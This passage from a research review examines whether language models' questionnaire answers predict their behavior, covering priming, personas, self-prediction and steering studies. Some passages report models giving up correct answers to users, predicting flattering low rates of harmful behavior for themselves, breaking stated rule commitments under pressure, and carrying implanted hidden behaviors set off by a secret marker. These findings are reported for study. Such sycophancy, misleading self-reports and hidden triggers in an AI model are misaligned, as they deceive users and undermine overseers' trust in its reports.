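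| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many dilemmas | No, but only two actions allowed |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | One choice | Yes |
| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | Yes | Yes | Yes | One reply | No |
| Bonás and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | One request | No |

A psychologist who knew only the human literature would have predicted weak results for the first three rows, but would have been surprised by the results of Contreras and of Taubenfeld and colleagues. Both asked about the behavior they later measured and combined many instances of it. Weigel and Newman found a correlation of .62 when they did this with people, while Contreras found .09 with 25 models.

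Memory may account for part of this difference. People who say they are cautious can base that on years of observing their own behavior. A model in a new conversation has no record of its replies to other users, so it has little to base its answers on unless training has given it accurate information about its own habits. Contreras suggests that training after the initial stage teaches models to describe themselves consistently as helpful and careful assistants without making their behavior fit the description. This would explain why the answers are so stable from run to run but predict so little of what the models do.

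### The best case for the questionnaires

Some results are more encouraging. Contreras's correlation of .40 for verbosity is about the same as the average correlation between attitudes and behavior in Kraus's meta-analysis. Self-reported verbosity didn't predict how many words a model wrote (.12), but it was somewhat better at predicting unrequested offers of further help (.35). Perhaps questionnaires work better for habits that are easy to see and that nobody has much reason to misreport. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* also describes a 2023 study by Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues, which found a personality test reliable and valid in 8 of 18 models. That study added random persona descriptions to the prompt to create variation.

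We should be careful about singling out successes after seeing the results. Verbosity was the best of five traits, and Qwen3-235B was the best of the 12 models that Han and colleagues tested. If traits and behavior were unrelated in all 12 models, at least one model would still look clearly better than chance about a quarter of the time.

A more hopeful explanation of the Qwen result is model size, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did better than the small models. If answers match behavior more closely as models improve, studies of older models will understate how well questionnaires now predict behavior. But Taubenfeld and colleagues included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both much newer than GPT-4o, and still found that self-reports predicted advice poorly.

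## Do matched questions predict language model behavior better?

Contreras, and separately Taubenfeld and colleagues, asked models about the same behavior they then measured, and the answers still predicted it poorly. Neither study compared those results with results from a general questionnaire given to the same models. Kocielnik and colleagues made that comparison in June 2026 with 11 models and four tasks. They also varied whether a model could see its answers while it acted, which makes their study the most direct test of the principle of compatibility in language models.

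### Matched and general questions about four tasks

One task is a card game. In each of 20 rounds, the model decides how many cards to turn over, from 0 to 32. Most cards add to its gains, but one to three are loss cards, which wipe out the round's gains and add a penalty. The average number of cards turned over measures risk-taking.

In the sycophancy task, the model answers 52 moral dilemmas with yes or no. It then gets each dilemma again from a user who favors the opposite answer, and the researchers count how often it switches.

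The honesty task has 30 general-knowledge questions. The model answers each in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then rates its confidence again when shown its answer. The researchers measure how well its confidence matches its accuracy and how much its confidence changes between the two ratings.

In the implicit bias task, the model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, such as Black and White. The score measures how closely its assignments follow stereotypes.

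The matched questionnaire has 13 statements about attitude, subjective norm, perceived control and intention, which the model rates from 1 to 7. Each task has two versions of this questionnaire, each about a different policy. The general questionnaire is a standard 44-statement Big Five inventory and is the same for every task.

| Task | Policy in one matched version | Policy in the other | A general statement: "I see myself as someone who…" |
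|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | A loss-averse strategy | A gain-seeking strategy | "worries a lot" |
| Sycophancy | Independent judgment | Deferring to the user when uncertain | "is helpful and unselfish with others" |
| Honesty | Well-calibrated confidence | Stable confidence | "does a thorough job" |
| Implicit bias | Unbiased categorization | Fast, intuitive categorization | "has a forgiving nature" |

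A matched statement for the card game reads "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and names the game and the next 20 rounds. It matches the behavior's context and time, but it describes the action vaguely. Two models could both agree completely, and then one could turn over 5 cards and the other 12, so Ajzen would probably have asked about the number of cards.

To get variation within each model, the researchers ran it under all 27 combinations of three temperatures, three random seeds and three short system prompts, one of them empty. They used both versions of the matched questionnaire with each combination, which gave 54 runs per model for each task. The experiment took about 103,000 calls to the models and cost about $200, so other laboratories could afford to repeat it.

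### Results in one conversation and in two

The researchers scored behavior by how well it matched the policy described in the questionnaire. A model that turned over few cards scored high if the questionnaire was about a loss-averse strategy and low if it was about a gain-seeking one. They correlated answers with these scores within each model, then averaged the correlations across models. The table uses attitude answers for honesty and intention answers for the other tasks.

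| Task | Matched questions, same conversation | Matched questions, separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .07 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | -.07 | .06 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .06 |
| Implicit bias | -.59 | -.66 | -.03 |

In the same conversation, answers to matched questions correlated .40 with behavior on average over the first three tasks, not far below the .47 that Armitage and Conner found between people's intentions and behavior. Including the bias task lowered the average to .25. Big Five answers predicted almost nothing. Only three of 88 correlations between a trait and a behavior were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction from the one expected.

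The correlations varied widely around the average of .40. For sycophancy, the researchers had expected the subjective norm to matter most, since the task is about social pressure, but it correlated only .19 with behavior. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged .75 over all the tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged -.53, so its answers tended to predict the opposite of its behavior.

In separate conversations, which are closer to ordinary use, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66) kept a clearly positive link. Four of the other nine models had a clearly negative one. Even the .53 for honesty came mostly from three models with correlations of .86 or more, while seven models were at .15 or below.

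The questionnaire looked sound. In separate conversations, models' attitudes correlated .70 with their intentions, compared with .49 in people. An engineer who checked only whether the answers fitted the theory would have had no reason to doubt them.

### Shared cause or priming?

Using separate conversations should remove a link caused by context priming, but not one caused by the model's training (common-cause coupling). Kocielnik and colleagues also checked how steady the behavior was.

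If a model's behavior doesn't depend on the questionnaire, it should be similar after the questionnaire and in a fresh conversation under the same settings. The correlation between the two was .98 for implicit bias, .45 for honesty, .41 for the card game and -.02 for sycophancy. Models' answers about sycophancy were much steadier (.59), so the link between answers and behavior seems to have collapsed because the behavior changed.

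The check doesn't compare two fresh conversations, so we can't tell how much of the instability in the card game comes from the questionnaire and how much from ordinary randomness.

The averages show the priming more plainly.

| What the model answered beforehand | Switched to the user's answer | Cards turned over per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 8.9 |
| Questions about independent judgment, or a loss-averse strategy | 0% | 8.1 |
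| Questions about deferring, or a gain-seeking strategy | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five questions | 17% | 13.2 |

Rating statements about independent judgment eliminated sycophancy, and rating statements about a gain-seeking strategy more than doubled the number of cards, even though the statements contained no instruction to follow a policy. Answering the Big Five questions, which mention neither cards nor users, also changed behavior. Even the questions about deferring made the models defer somewhat less, so the models weren't simply adopting whatever they had read about.

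A matched question can work as an instruction as well as a measurement. Suppose the engineer asks the assistant how strongly it intends to look for a backup before deleting anything, and then has it delete a folder in the same conversation. The assistant may look for a backup because the question brought it up. The engineer would see a high score followed by careful behavior, but the assistant might not look for a backup when users haven't asked the question. Martorell and Bianchi found a related problem with mood ratings, where the question changed the state the model was supposed to report.

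### How two wordings can produce a correlation

The 54 runs behind each correlation differ in their settings and in which policy the questionnaire described, and the policy matters far more. In the paper's scatter plots for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the runs form two separate clouds, one for each policy. Among runs with the same policy, higher ratings went with a better fit only in the card game.

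This changes what the negative correlation for implicit bias means. Suppose that in every run, a model rates its intention to categorize without bias at 7 and its intention to categorize intuitively at 4, and shows a bias of .9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy in the questionnaire | Stated intention | Bias | Fit with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased categorization | 7 | .9 | .1 |
| Fast, intuitive categorization | 4 | .9 | .9 |

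The correlation between intention and fit is -1, although the model's bias never changed. The model's stated intention to be unbiased is inconsistent with its biased behavior, but the correlation doesn't mean that a stronger intention to avoid bias goes with more bias. The within-model slope of -.63 for stereotyped associations seemed to suggest that it does, but that slope comes from the same scoring. When the researchers instead compared the raw bias scores after the two wordings, differences in intention correlated .16 with differences in bias.

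Kocielnik and colleagues count the negative correlations for implicit bias as agreeing with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. By their count, 41 of 77 correlations were significant and in the expected direction, including eight of these negative ones. This count is generous, because stated and implicit attitudes in people usually correlate weakly and positively, at about .15 to .25. The researchers also included the bias task partly as a case where the theory shouldn't predict behavior, which would suggest a correlation near zero. Without that task, 33 of 66 correlations still count, so the general finding for the same conversation doesn't depend on it.

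The near-perfect stability of bias (.98) probably has the same explanation. If a model's bias is .9 with and without the questionnaire, its fit will be .1 for one wording and .9 for the other in both cases, and the two sets of scores will correlate almost perfectly. The average bias was similar after the Big Five questions (.86) and without any questions (.91), so the questionnaire seems to have little effect on it. But behavior that hardly varies is weak evidence that answers and behavior share a cause. Models may simply rate the more admirable policy higher.

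Honesty is the best candidate for a shared cause, but its two policies, well-calibrated confidence and stable confidence, are not opposites. A model can have both at once, and no single measure of behavior covers both. The .53 figure could therefore arise if models preferred one policy and also happened to score better on the measure for it. The researchers call this case provisional.

The evidence from the card game is stronger. When the two wordings were compared under the same settings, differences in intention correlated .46 with differences in the number of cards, up from .22 in the main analysis. But the rating and the game were in the same conversation, so a model that goes along with whatever it reads would raise both its rating and its number of cards. In separate conversations, the correlation was only .12.

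The comparison also favored the matched questionnaire. It had two wordings that could shift both answers and behavior, while only the temperatures, seeds and system prompts varied for the Big Five. Those settings had little repeatable effect on the traits, since trait scores from two conversations under the same settings correlated between .01 and .10. By the attenuation formula, even a true correlation of .50 between a stable trait and behavior would appear as .16 at most. The gap between .40 and .07 therefore exaggerates how much matching helps, although the Big Five might well have failed a fairer test too.

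All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Do personas restore the link?

Changing the temperature or seed doesn't give a model a character, so perhaps the model had no stable disposition for its answers to reflect. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues replaced these settings with 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a TV set designer.

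The personas made the answers more consistent across conversations but did not restore the link between answers and behavior. The correlation between intention ratings from two conversations rose from .53 to .67, and the correlation for openness scores rose from .01 to .61.

| Task, in separate conversations | Ordinary settings | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy | -.07 | .09 |
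| Card game | .12 | .10 |
| Implicit bias | -.66 | -.63 |

Nine models started without a clearly positive link, and none of them gained one. The other two kept theirs, but it weakened from .65 to .40 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from .66 to .50 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers picked personas whose descriptions differed as much as possible, but most of these descriptions have nothing to do with the tasks. For example, there is no obvious reason for a set designer to take more risks with cards than a hobby potter. If the personas gave the models no reason to act differently, there was little difference in behavior for the answers to predict. Personas written to be cautious or reckless would make a better test, although Han and colleagues used a persona written to be agreeable, and it still hardly affected sycophancy.

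One persona result is also evidence against matched questions predicting behavior better, though a single result like this could easily be luck. In the same conversation, openness correlated .21 with risk-taking in the card game, while the matched intention questions correlated .13.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of general and specific descriptions in four smaller open models. They derived directions in the activations from general descriptions of personality and from specific task instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible", then pushed the activations along each direction while the model answered questionnaires or did risk-taking tasks. Directions from personality descriptions clearly changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons but clearly changed behavior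 in none of 40. Directions from task instructions often changed both.

Part of that advantage may come from the wording of the instructions. After the researchers removed surface features of the instructions, mainly cues about quantity, the task directions kept only 32 percent of their effect on behavior. But in a game where taking a risk means turning over more cards, a cue about quantity is also part of the instruction's meaning, so removing it may remove some of what they wanted to measure.

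### Asking models to predict their own behavior

The closest possible match is to show a model the exact situations used to test its behavior and ask how often it would behave in a given way. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this with nine models and nine existing tests of behaviors such as sycophancy, discrimination and lying under pressure. Three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were newer than any that Kocielnik and colleagues used.

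Each test covers many conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is an exam subject, and the behavior is how often the model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. The model predicts its rate for every subject, and the correlation between predicted and actual rates shows whether its predictions are higher for subjects where it gives in more often. The researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

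| What the model sees | Predictions about itself | Predictions about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 |
| The exact test questions | .24 | .28 |

More detail improved prediction, as the principle of compatibility implies, but the better result was only about a quarter of the maximum possible given the random error in the measured behavior. Presenting the situation as a conflict between the model's stated values gave a result of only .09.

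The models also seem to have had little knowledge specific to themselves. Their predictions were no better when they were asked about themselves than when they were asked about AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behavior better (.35) than its own predictions did. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned how AI assistants typically behave from text about such assistants, and that they describe this typical behavior when asked what they would do.

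Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. From a description alone, they predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user on any exam subject, so its answers couldn't be used to tell the subjects apart.

The newer models did not clearly do better than the smaller ones. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the newer models' predictions from the exact questions correlated .36 with behavior and the smaller models' correlated .32, a difference that could be due to chance.

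These correlations compare situations for one model, so they don't show whether an assistant's predictions would change correctly after the engineer adds an instruction. They do suggest that the engineer could learn more about which situations are risky by running several other assistants on the deletion tasks than by questioning this one, since the average behavior of other models correlated .53 with a model's own. But those runs wouldn't show what the security instruction had changed, because the other assistants never received it.

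Training can improve self-prediction, within limits. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior, the models got better at the kind of prediction they had practiced. But the training also changed their behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead trained a small add-on for each model they examined. With these add-ons, models reported seven hidden behaviors that researchers had implanted, such as switching to French after a secret marker.

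A matched question also can't distinguish between models if they all give the same answer. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models stated how committed they were to complying with their rules before a scenario put them under pressure. A judge rated every statement at least 4 out of 5. GLM then broke the commitment in 6.2 percent of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5 percent and Gemma in 2.9 percent. The answers were mostly accurate, but they didn't help predict which runs would fail. Questions about what the rules require in a specific situation might have predicted this better, but the researchers did not try them.

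*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models personas with 24 different sets of preferences, and their answers did vary. The researchers measured these preferences with established tests and also inferred them from play in strategic games. Both methods covered the same kinds of preference, but the test results did not consistently account for how the language models played. Statistical models fitted to play in one game did help predict play in others.

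## When a model is steered, does its behavior move with its answers?

A questionnaire that poorly predicts which of several models is the most careful could still show how an instruction affects one of them. Suppose the engineer's instruction raises the assistant's security score from 4 to 6. The engineer might conclude that the model now ranks security above its other values, that it will act on this ranking, and that a stronger instruction would make it more careful still. The questionnaire alone can support the claim about ranking, at least for the model's answers. To test whether the model acts on the ranking, the engineer has to measure its behavior with and without the instruction, and to test whether a stronger instruction makes it more careful, the engineer has to measure its behavior at several strengths.

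### Comparing the change in behavior with the change in answers

One way to compare the two changes is to divide one by the other:

change ratio = *d* for behavior / *d* for answers

Each *d* is again a difference measured in standard deviations, here between the model with and without steering. In the experiments with people that Webb and Sheeran pooled, the ratio was 0.36 / 0.66, or about .55. A ratio near zero means steering changed the answers but hardly changed behavior, and a negative ratio means the two moved in opposite directions.

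The human figure is only a loose benchmark, mostly because *d* depends on the standard deviation. For people, the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ, but for a single model the engineer has to choose what to vary. Suppose the instruction raises the share of deletions with a backup check from 20 to 60 percent. A yes-or-no outcome with a 20 percent rate has a standard deviation of .40, so *d* for behavior is 1. If the engineer repeats the questionnaire under one prompt, the security scores might have a standard deviation of only .25. The rise from 4 to 6 is then a *d* of 8, and the ratio is .125. If the engineer instead uses 30 personas whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, *d* for answers is 2 and the ratio is .50. The assistant is equally careful in both cases, so the raw changes are worth reporting too.

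The experiments with people also changed intentions to do a particular act, such as exercising, and then measured that act. A value is much broader, so we should expect a lower ratio for any single act. Even a high ratio doesn't show that the answers and the behavior have a common source, since one prompt can change each separately.

### Questionnaires and the replies a model is likely to write

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with how likely the models were to write particular replies to real questions. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. Each answered a long and a short questionnaire about Schwartz's values (the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21) and a long and a short one about the Big Five traits.

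The behavior test used a dataset called Value Portrait. It has 104 queries that people had sent to chatbots, advice columns or forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people filled in questionnaires and rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing security, for example, if people who scored higher on security in the questionnaires tended to rate it as more similar to their own thinking.

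A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to write any given reply. For each of the ten values, Song and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the replies expressing that value, first within each query and then across queries. They ranked the values by these averages and compared the ranking with those from the questionnaires.

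| Rankings compared | Correlation for values | Correlation for Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | .31 | .26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | .28 | .11 |

The averages hide large differences between models. The PVQ-40 ranking correlated .72 with the reply probabilities for Qwen2.5-72B and -.08 for Qwen3-30B.

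Song and colleagues went back to the human data to check whether the replies are related to what the questionnaires measure. They used four-fifths of the people to decide which replies expressed which values, then tested the rest. The people in the test group gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles, so the link exists for people. But they rated replies on a scale, which is much closer to filling in a questionnaire than to writing a reply. The same test for a model would be to ask it to rate the replies too.

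The probability of a fixed reply also depends on many things besides values, such as length and awkward wording, which both make it lower. Correcting for length did not close the gap between the two kinds of measure, but differences in wording remain. The value a reply expressed accounted for about 8 percent of the variation between replies in people's ratings, compared with 2 percent expected by chance. It accounted for about 4 percent in the models' reply probabilities, which is no more than expected by chance. The signal was weak even in people's ratings, so modest noise from wording could have hidden it in the models.

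### Items that reveal what they measure

On the PVQ-40 itself, the value an item measures accounted for 53 percent of the variation in models' answers, compared with 23 percent by chance. Song and colleagues suspected that models were recognizing what each item was about and then answering consistently. For example, a Big Five item about having a forgiving nature is easy to recognize as a measure of agreeableness. When asked whether an item measured a given value or trait, models scored between .69 and .83 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they scored .09 for the queries and replies.

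The researchers then rewrote all 84 items of the two long questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. "Is talkative", for instance, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation that the trait accounted for fell from 49 to 24 percent on the Big Five questionnaire, with a drop in all eight models. On the PVQ-40 it fell from 53 to 43 percent, with a drop in only five of the eight models, which could be due to chance.

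But the rewritten items are narrower. Someone can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in the room, so people might answer these items less consistently too. The experiment shows that wording matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of recognizing the trait from the effect of answering a more specific question.

### What demographic personas changed

The results so far are for unsteered models. Song and colleagues also told seven of the models to adopt demographic personas, such as a person over 80 or a right-wing person, and compared the resulting changes in the ten values with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. The table shows the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

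| Persona | Similarity to people, PVQ-40 answers | Similarity to people, reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Male | .68 | -.59 |
| Female | .06 | .62 |
| Aged 20 to 39 | .95 | -.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | .89 | .05 |
| Right-wing | .70 | -.69 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .65 |
| No university education | .53 | -.40 |
| University education | .10 | .35 |
| *Average* | *.60* | *-.03* |

The questionnaire answers shifted in much the same way that real groups differ, but the reply probabilities seem to have shifted at random. Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaires overestimate how well models can play such personas.

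The last column may have a simpler explanation. In three of the four pairs, the two similarities are almost equal and opposite, as we would expect if adding any persona changed the replies in much the same way. Men's and women's values differ in opposite directions, so a change that brings a model closer to women takes it further from men. Such a shared change would produce an average near zero, and it could hide a smaller, realistic difference between the male and female personas. Comparing the two personas with each other, instead of comparing each with the unsteered model, would remove the shared change.

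A change ratio can mislead when it is calculated from averages that ignore direction. The personas changed PVQ-40 scores by an average of 0.67 times the spread among a model's ten values, and reply scores by 0.37 times the spread among those scores. The ratio is .55, the same as the figure for people, but many of the changes in replies went in the wrong direction. The engineer therefore has to decide beforehand which change in behavior would count as following the value, and count any change in the other direction as negative.

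Real demographic groups differed by only 0.20 on the same measure, so the differences on the questionnaire were more than three times too large. A model that played its persona accurately would have changed its replies only slightly.

### Prompts that name a value

Yehudai and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion using prompts that name and describe a value. Their seven models reproduced Schwartz's circle on the PVQ-40 fairly well, with similarity scores mostly around .8 (1 is a perfect match with people). Prompts for conservation or self-enhancement values also made models agree more with conservative political statements, as happens in people. This is good evidence that a prompt can make a model's answers follow an intended ranking of values.

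Their evidence about action is weaker because four of their five "behavior" measures are questionnaires. The table shows how closely each measure's correlations with values matched those in humans, averaged over the seven models.

| Measure | What the model had to do | Similarity to the human pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | Keep 15 shekels or give them up for others | .78 |
| Everyday behavior | Rate how often it had done each of 85 things in the past year | .73 |
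| Big Five | Rate 60 statements about itself | .64 |
| Donation causes | Rate how likely it was to donate to each of nine kinds of cause | .45 |
| Prosocialness | Rate how often 16 statements about helping and sharing were true of it | .39 |

A language model's answers about everyday behavior show its picture of a person with that value. They can't be reports of its own behavior, because it has no past year in which it could have done the 85 things listed. Only the charity game requires the model to make a choice, and the human pattern for that game comes from 46 business students, so each correlation in that pattern could easily be off by .2.

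The value prompt also came before every task. Yehudai and colleagues gave the PVQ-40 and the behavior measures in independent runs, so any correlation between values and behavior reflects differences between the prompts. A model told that it greatly values security rates the security portraits highly, and it gives cautious answers to another questionnaire when given the same sentence again. This consistency is useful for simulating survey respondents, which was the study's purpose, but it doesn't show what the assistant will do with a folder.

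In another experiment, the researchers replaced the value prompt with a PVQ-40 that a value-prompted model had already filled in. The average similarity to human patterns fell from .59 to .42, but the models differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly higher with the completed questionnaire (.68) than with the prompt (.66), while Llama-3-8B fell from .51 to .18. Some models can evidently infer a value from a list of answers and then answer other questions accordingly. The experiment deliberately used the priming that Kocielnik and colleagues found. Its results are another reason to keep the engineer's questionnaire out of the conversation in which the assistant acts.

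### Personality in social media posts

Writing free text is a harder test than answering another questionnaire. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues steered models with adjectives for the Big Five traits. Words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" set nine levels of each trait, from extremely low to extremely high. Combining these 45 levels with 50 short biographies, such as one of a person who likes remodeling homes, gave 2,250 prompts.

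Under these prompts, four models, including GPT-4o, answered a 300-item personality questionnaire and separately wrote social media posts. A program designed to infer personality from text then scored the posts. Questionnaire scores and post scores correlated .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

The comparison with people favors the models. The prompts spread the models over the whole range of each trait, while the people were not told to be, for example, extremely neurotic. A wider range usually produces a higher correlation.

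The prompt may also explain the whole link between answers and posts. On average, the prompted level of a trait correlated about .77 with the personality in the posts. It also correlated at least .80 with questionnaire scores in eleven of the twelve models that took that test. If we suppose a typical figure of .90 for the questionnaire, and if the prompt is all that connects the two measures, they should correlate at about

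.90 × .77 = .69

This is close to the .67 that Serapio-García and colleagues found. The calculation is rough because the three correlations come from different sets of prompts, but it suggests that someone who already knew the prompt would learn little more about the posts from the questionnaire.

Steering clearly changed the posts, however, and did so by degrees, which is the best evidence that stronger steering can move behavior further. This result also allows a rough estimate of the change ratio. When a measure correlates *r* with the prompted level, one standard deviation of prompting moves it by *r* / √(1 - *r*²) times the spread among runs at the same level. For the posts, this is .77 / .64, or 1.2. For a questionnaire correlation of .90, it is 2.1. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about .58, although it would be .91 if the questionnaire correlation were .80 and .40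 if it were .95. Any of these would compare reasonably well with the .55 for people.

But the behavior here was writing posts that sounded like someone with the trait. Under the prompt for extreme neuroticism, one model's posts were full of words such as "hate", "depressed" and "stressed". A model can produce such words by elaborating on the adjectives in its prompt, without having to work out what a neurotic person would do.

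### Why do the studies disagree?

The table compares these three studies with the test in which Han and colleagues gave models an agreeable persona.

| Study | Steering prompt | Behavior | Same prompt in both measures? | Did behavior follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yehudai and colleagues | A value and its description | Four questionnaires and a game | Yes | Yes |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Trait adjectives at nine levels | Style and content of posts | Yes | Yes |
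| Song and colleagues | A demographic group | Probability of fixed replies | Yes | No clear sign |
| Han and colleagues | An agreeable persona | Giving up a moral judgment | Yes | Barely |

The prompt was present during both measures in every study, so its presence can't explain why the measures disagree. It does explain how the first two studies could succeed even if the models had no general disposition, because each task began with the same words.

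The strength of the prompt is a more promising explanation. "Greatly values security" pushes a model toward security more directly than "over 80" does. A model given a demographic persona has to infer which values such a person probably has, and then what those values imply for a reply. Song and colleagues' models managed the first step, since their questionnaire answers shifted realistically, so any failure was in the second. But an explicit prompt isn't always enough. Han and colleagues described the agreeable persona openly, and it hardly affected sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues' personas did not restore the link between answers and behavior, but most of them gave the models no reason to act differently.

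Similarity between the prompt and the behavior fits all four results better. Behavior followed the answers when the words of the prompt applied almost directly to the task, as "anxious" applies to an anxious post. It followed them poorly when the model had to infer that a trait or value was relevant. None of the four studies changed one of these features while holding the others fixed, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

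Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, provide some support for it. They tried to make models' advice fit the values of particular users, whose profiles came from 152 Americans who had completed the 57-item PVQ. One prompt described the user's priorities on all 19 values in a newer version of Schwartz's theory. Another named only the two values that mattered most for the question at hand. To choose them, the researchers multiplied each value's importance to the user, measured from that user's own average, by its relevance to the question:

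priority = importance × relevance

Each value's relevance to a question was 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose a user scores +1.0 on security, +1.4 on concern for nature and +0.6 on achievement, and asks whether to leave a permanent job. If security and achievement have a relevance of 1 and nature has a relevance of 0, the prompt names security and achievement, although the user cares most about nature.

The advice fitted the user's profile better with the short, targeted prompt than with the full profile, even though the full profile contained the same information. The models apparently had trouble picking out the part that applied. The short prompt also named relevant values that the user cared little about, and leaving these out made the advice fit less well. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not test whether the prompts changed the models' own questionnaire answers, so their study doesn't give a change ratio.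 But it suggests that the principle of compatibility may apply to steering as well as to measurement. If it does, an instruction to check for backups should protect the folder better than an instruction to value security.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Further training is a cleaner test, because no steering text is present when the model acts. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* trained three small open models to rate statements expressing one value 1 out of 6, the lowest rating, and to keep their usual ratings for the other nine values. The training examples contained only survey statements and ratings. As a control, the researchers trained each model on its own unchanged ratings.

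They then showed the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In one post, the writer has just escaped debt and refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. Someone who values security should side with the writer, and someone who doesn't should be more inclined to side with the friend. GPT-4o had labeled each post this way, and two people who checked 290 of the labels found them generally reasonable.

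The researchers measured how the probabilities of the possible verdicts changed relative to the control:

gain = change in low-value verdict - change in high-value verdict + ½ × change in the remaining verdict

If 30 percentage points move from the verdict that fits high security to the one that fits low security, the gain is 60.

| Value that training lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
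|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 11 | 12 | 61 |
| Achievement | 14 | 19 | 40 |
| Self-direction | 13 | 26 | 9 |
| Universalism | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Power | -1 | 7 | 5 |
| Conformity | -4 | -2 | -3 |

Training on survey answers alone changed the models' verdicts on disputes outside the survey, usually in the expected direction. For security, the verdicts changed in all three models. This result gives the most reason to hope that answers and behavior can share a source, because neither a prompt nor the earlier answers were present to connect them.

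Some of the smaller gains may be artifacts of the formula. If a model moves 10 points from each side to the remaining verdict, the formula records a gain of 10 even though the model has only become less decided. A verdict on someone else's conduct is also closer to an opinion than to an act. In a second test, a text-based game that rewards achieving goals, steering down the value of achievement had the clearest effect, and steering down power had mixed effects.

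Conformity is the important exception. Training changed the models' survey answers about it, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. An engineer who looked only at the survey would have missed this. In the study, statements about doing something carried over to the verdicts more reliably than statements about restraint, deference or keeping things as they are. This may explain part of conformity's failure, since conformity is largely about restraint. It can't explain all of it, because security carried over well even though much of it is about keeping things as they are.

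The method of steering mattered too. Using the same statements, the researchers trained the models to prefer one statement over its opposite and, separately, pushed the models' activations away from the value. Average gains were between 5 and 19 for training on ratings, between -4 and 1 for preference training, and between -1 and 1 for activation steering. Better settings might have improved the two weaker methods.

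Song and colleagues' results suggest that this success may not generalize. They compared four pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. After tuning, questionnaire scores for helpful and caring values and traits rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the matching scores for the models' replies rose in seven and fell in five.

### Steering toward one person's survey answers

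Activation steering can work well on a survey and still have little effect on free text. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to convert a person's survey answers into a direction, then adds it to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make the model answer other questions as that person would. Without steering, the model put everyone at the same point on a scale running roughly from secular to religious and traditional. With steering, the positions it gave people not included in training correlated .73 with the positions calculated from their own answers.

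To test free text, Xu and colleagues used a different survey of 858 Americans and replaced the direction with a learned prefix, a short string of numbers that the model processes like words. The model wrote opinions on behalf of 686 people, and another language model judged which side each text took. Using the person's own profile instead of the average profile raised agreement with that person's survey answers by 1.2 percentage points, a statistically reliable but tiny gain.

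We can't divide one result by the other because the surveys and interventions differed. Knowing the person also helped little with multiple-choice answers on the second survey, so free text isn't the only reason for the small gain. Xu and colleagues list "Surveys are not behavior" among the limitations, and we don't yet know whether their method changes what a model does in a concrete dilemma.

The study also found that steering can look more successful than it is. When the researchers put people's beliefs about the world into an ordinary prompt, 78 percent of the texts recited those beliefs, sometimes while arguing for the side the person opposed. A judge who looked only for signs of the person's worldview would have rated these texts highly. The engineer should therefore check whether the assistant recommends the secure option, not just whether it talks about security.

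### When stronger training stops showing up in the answers

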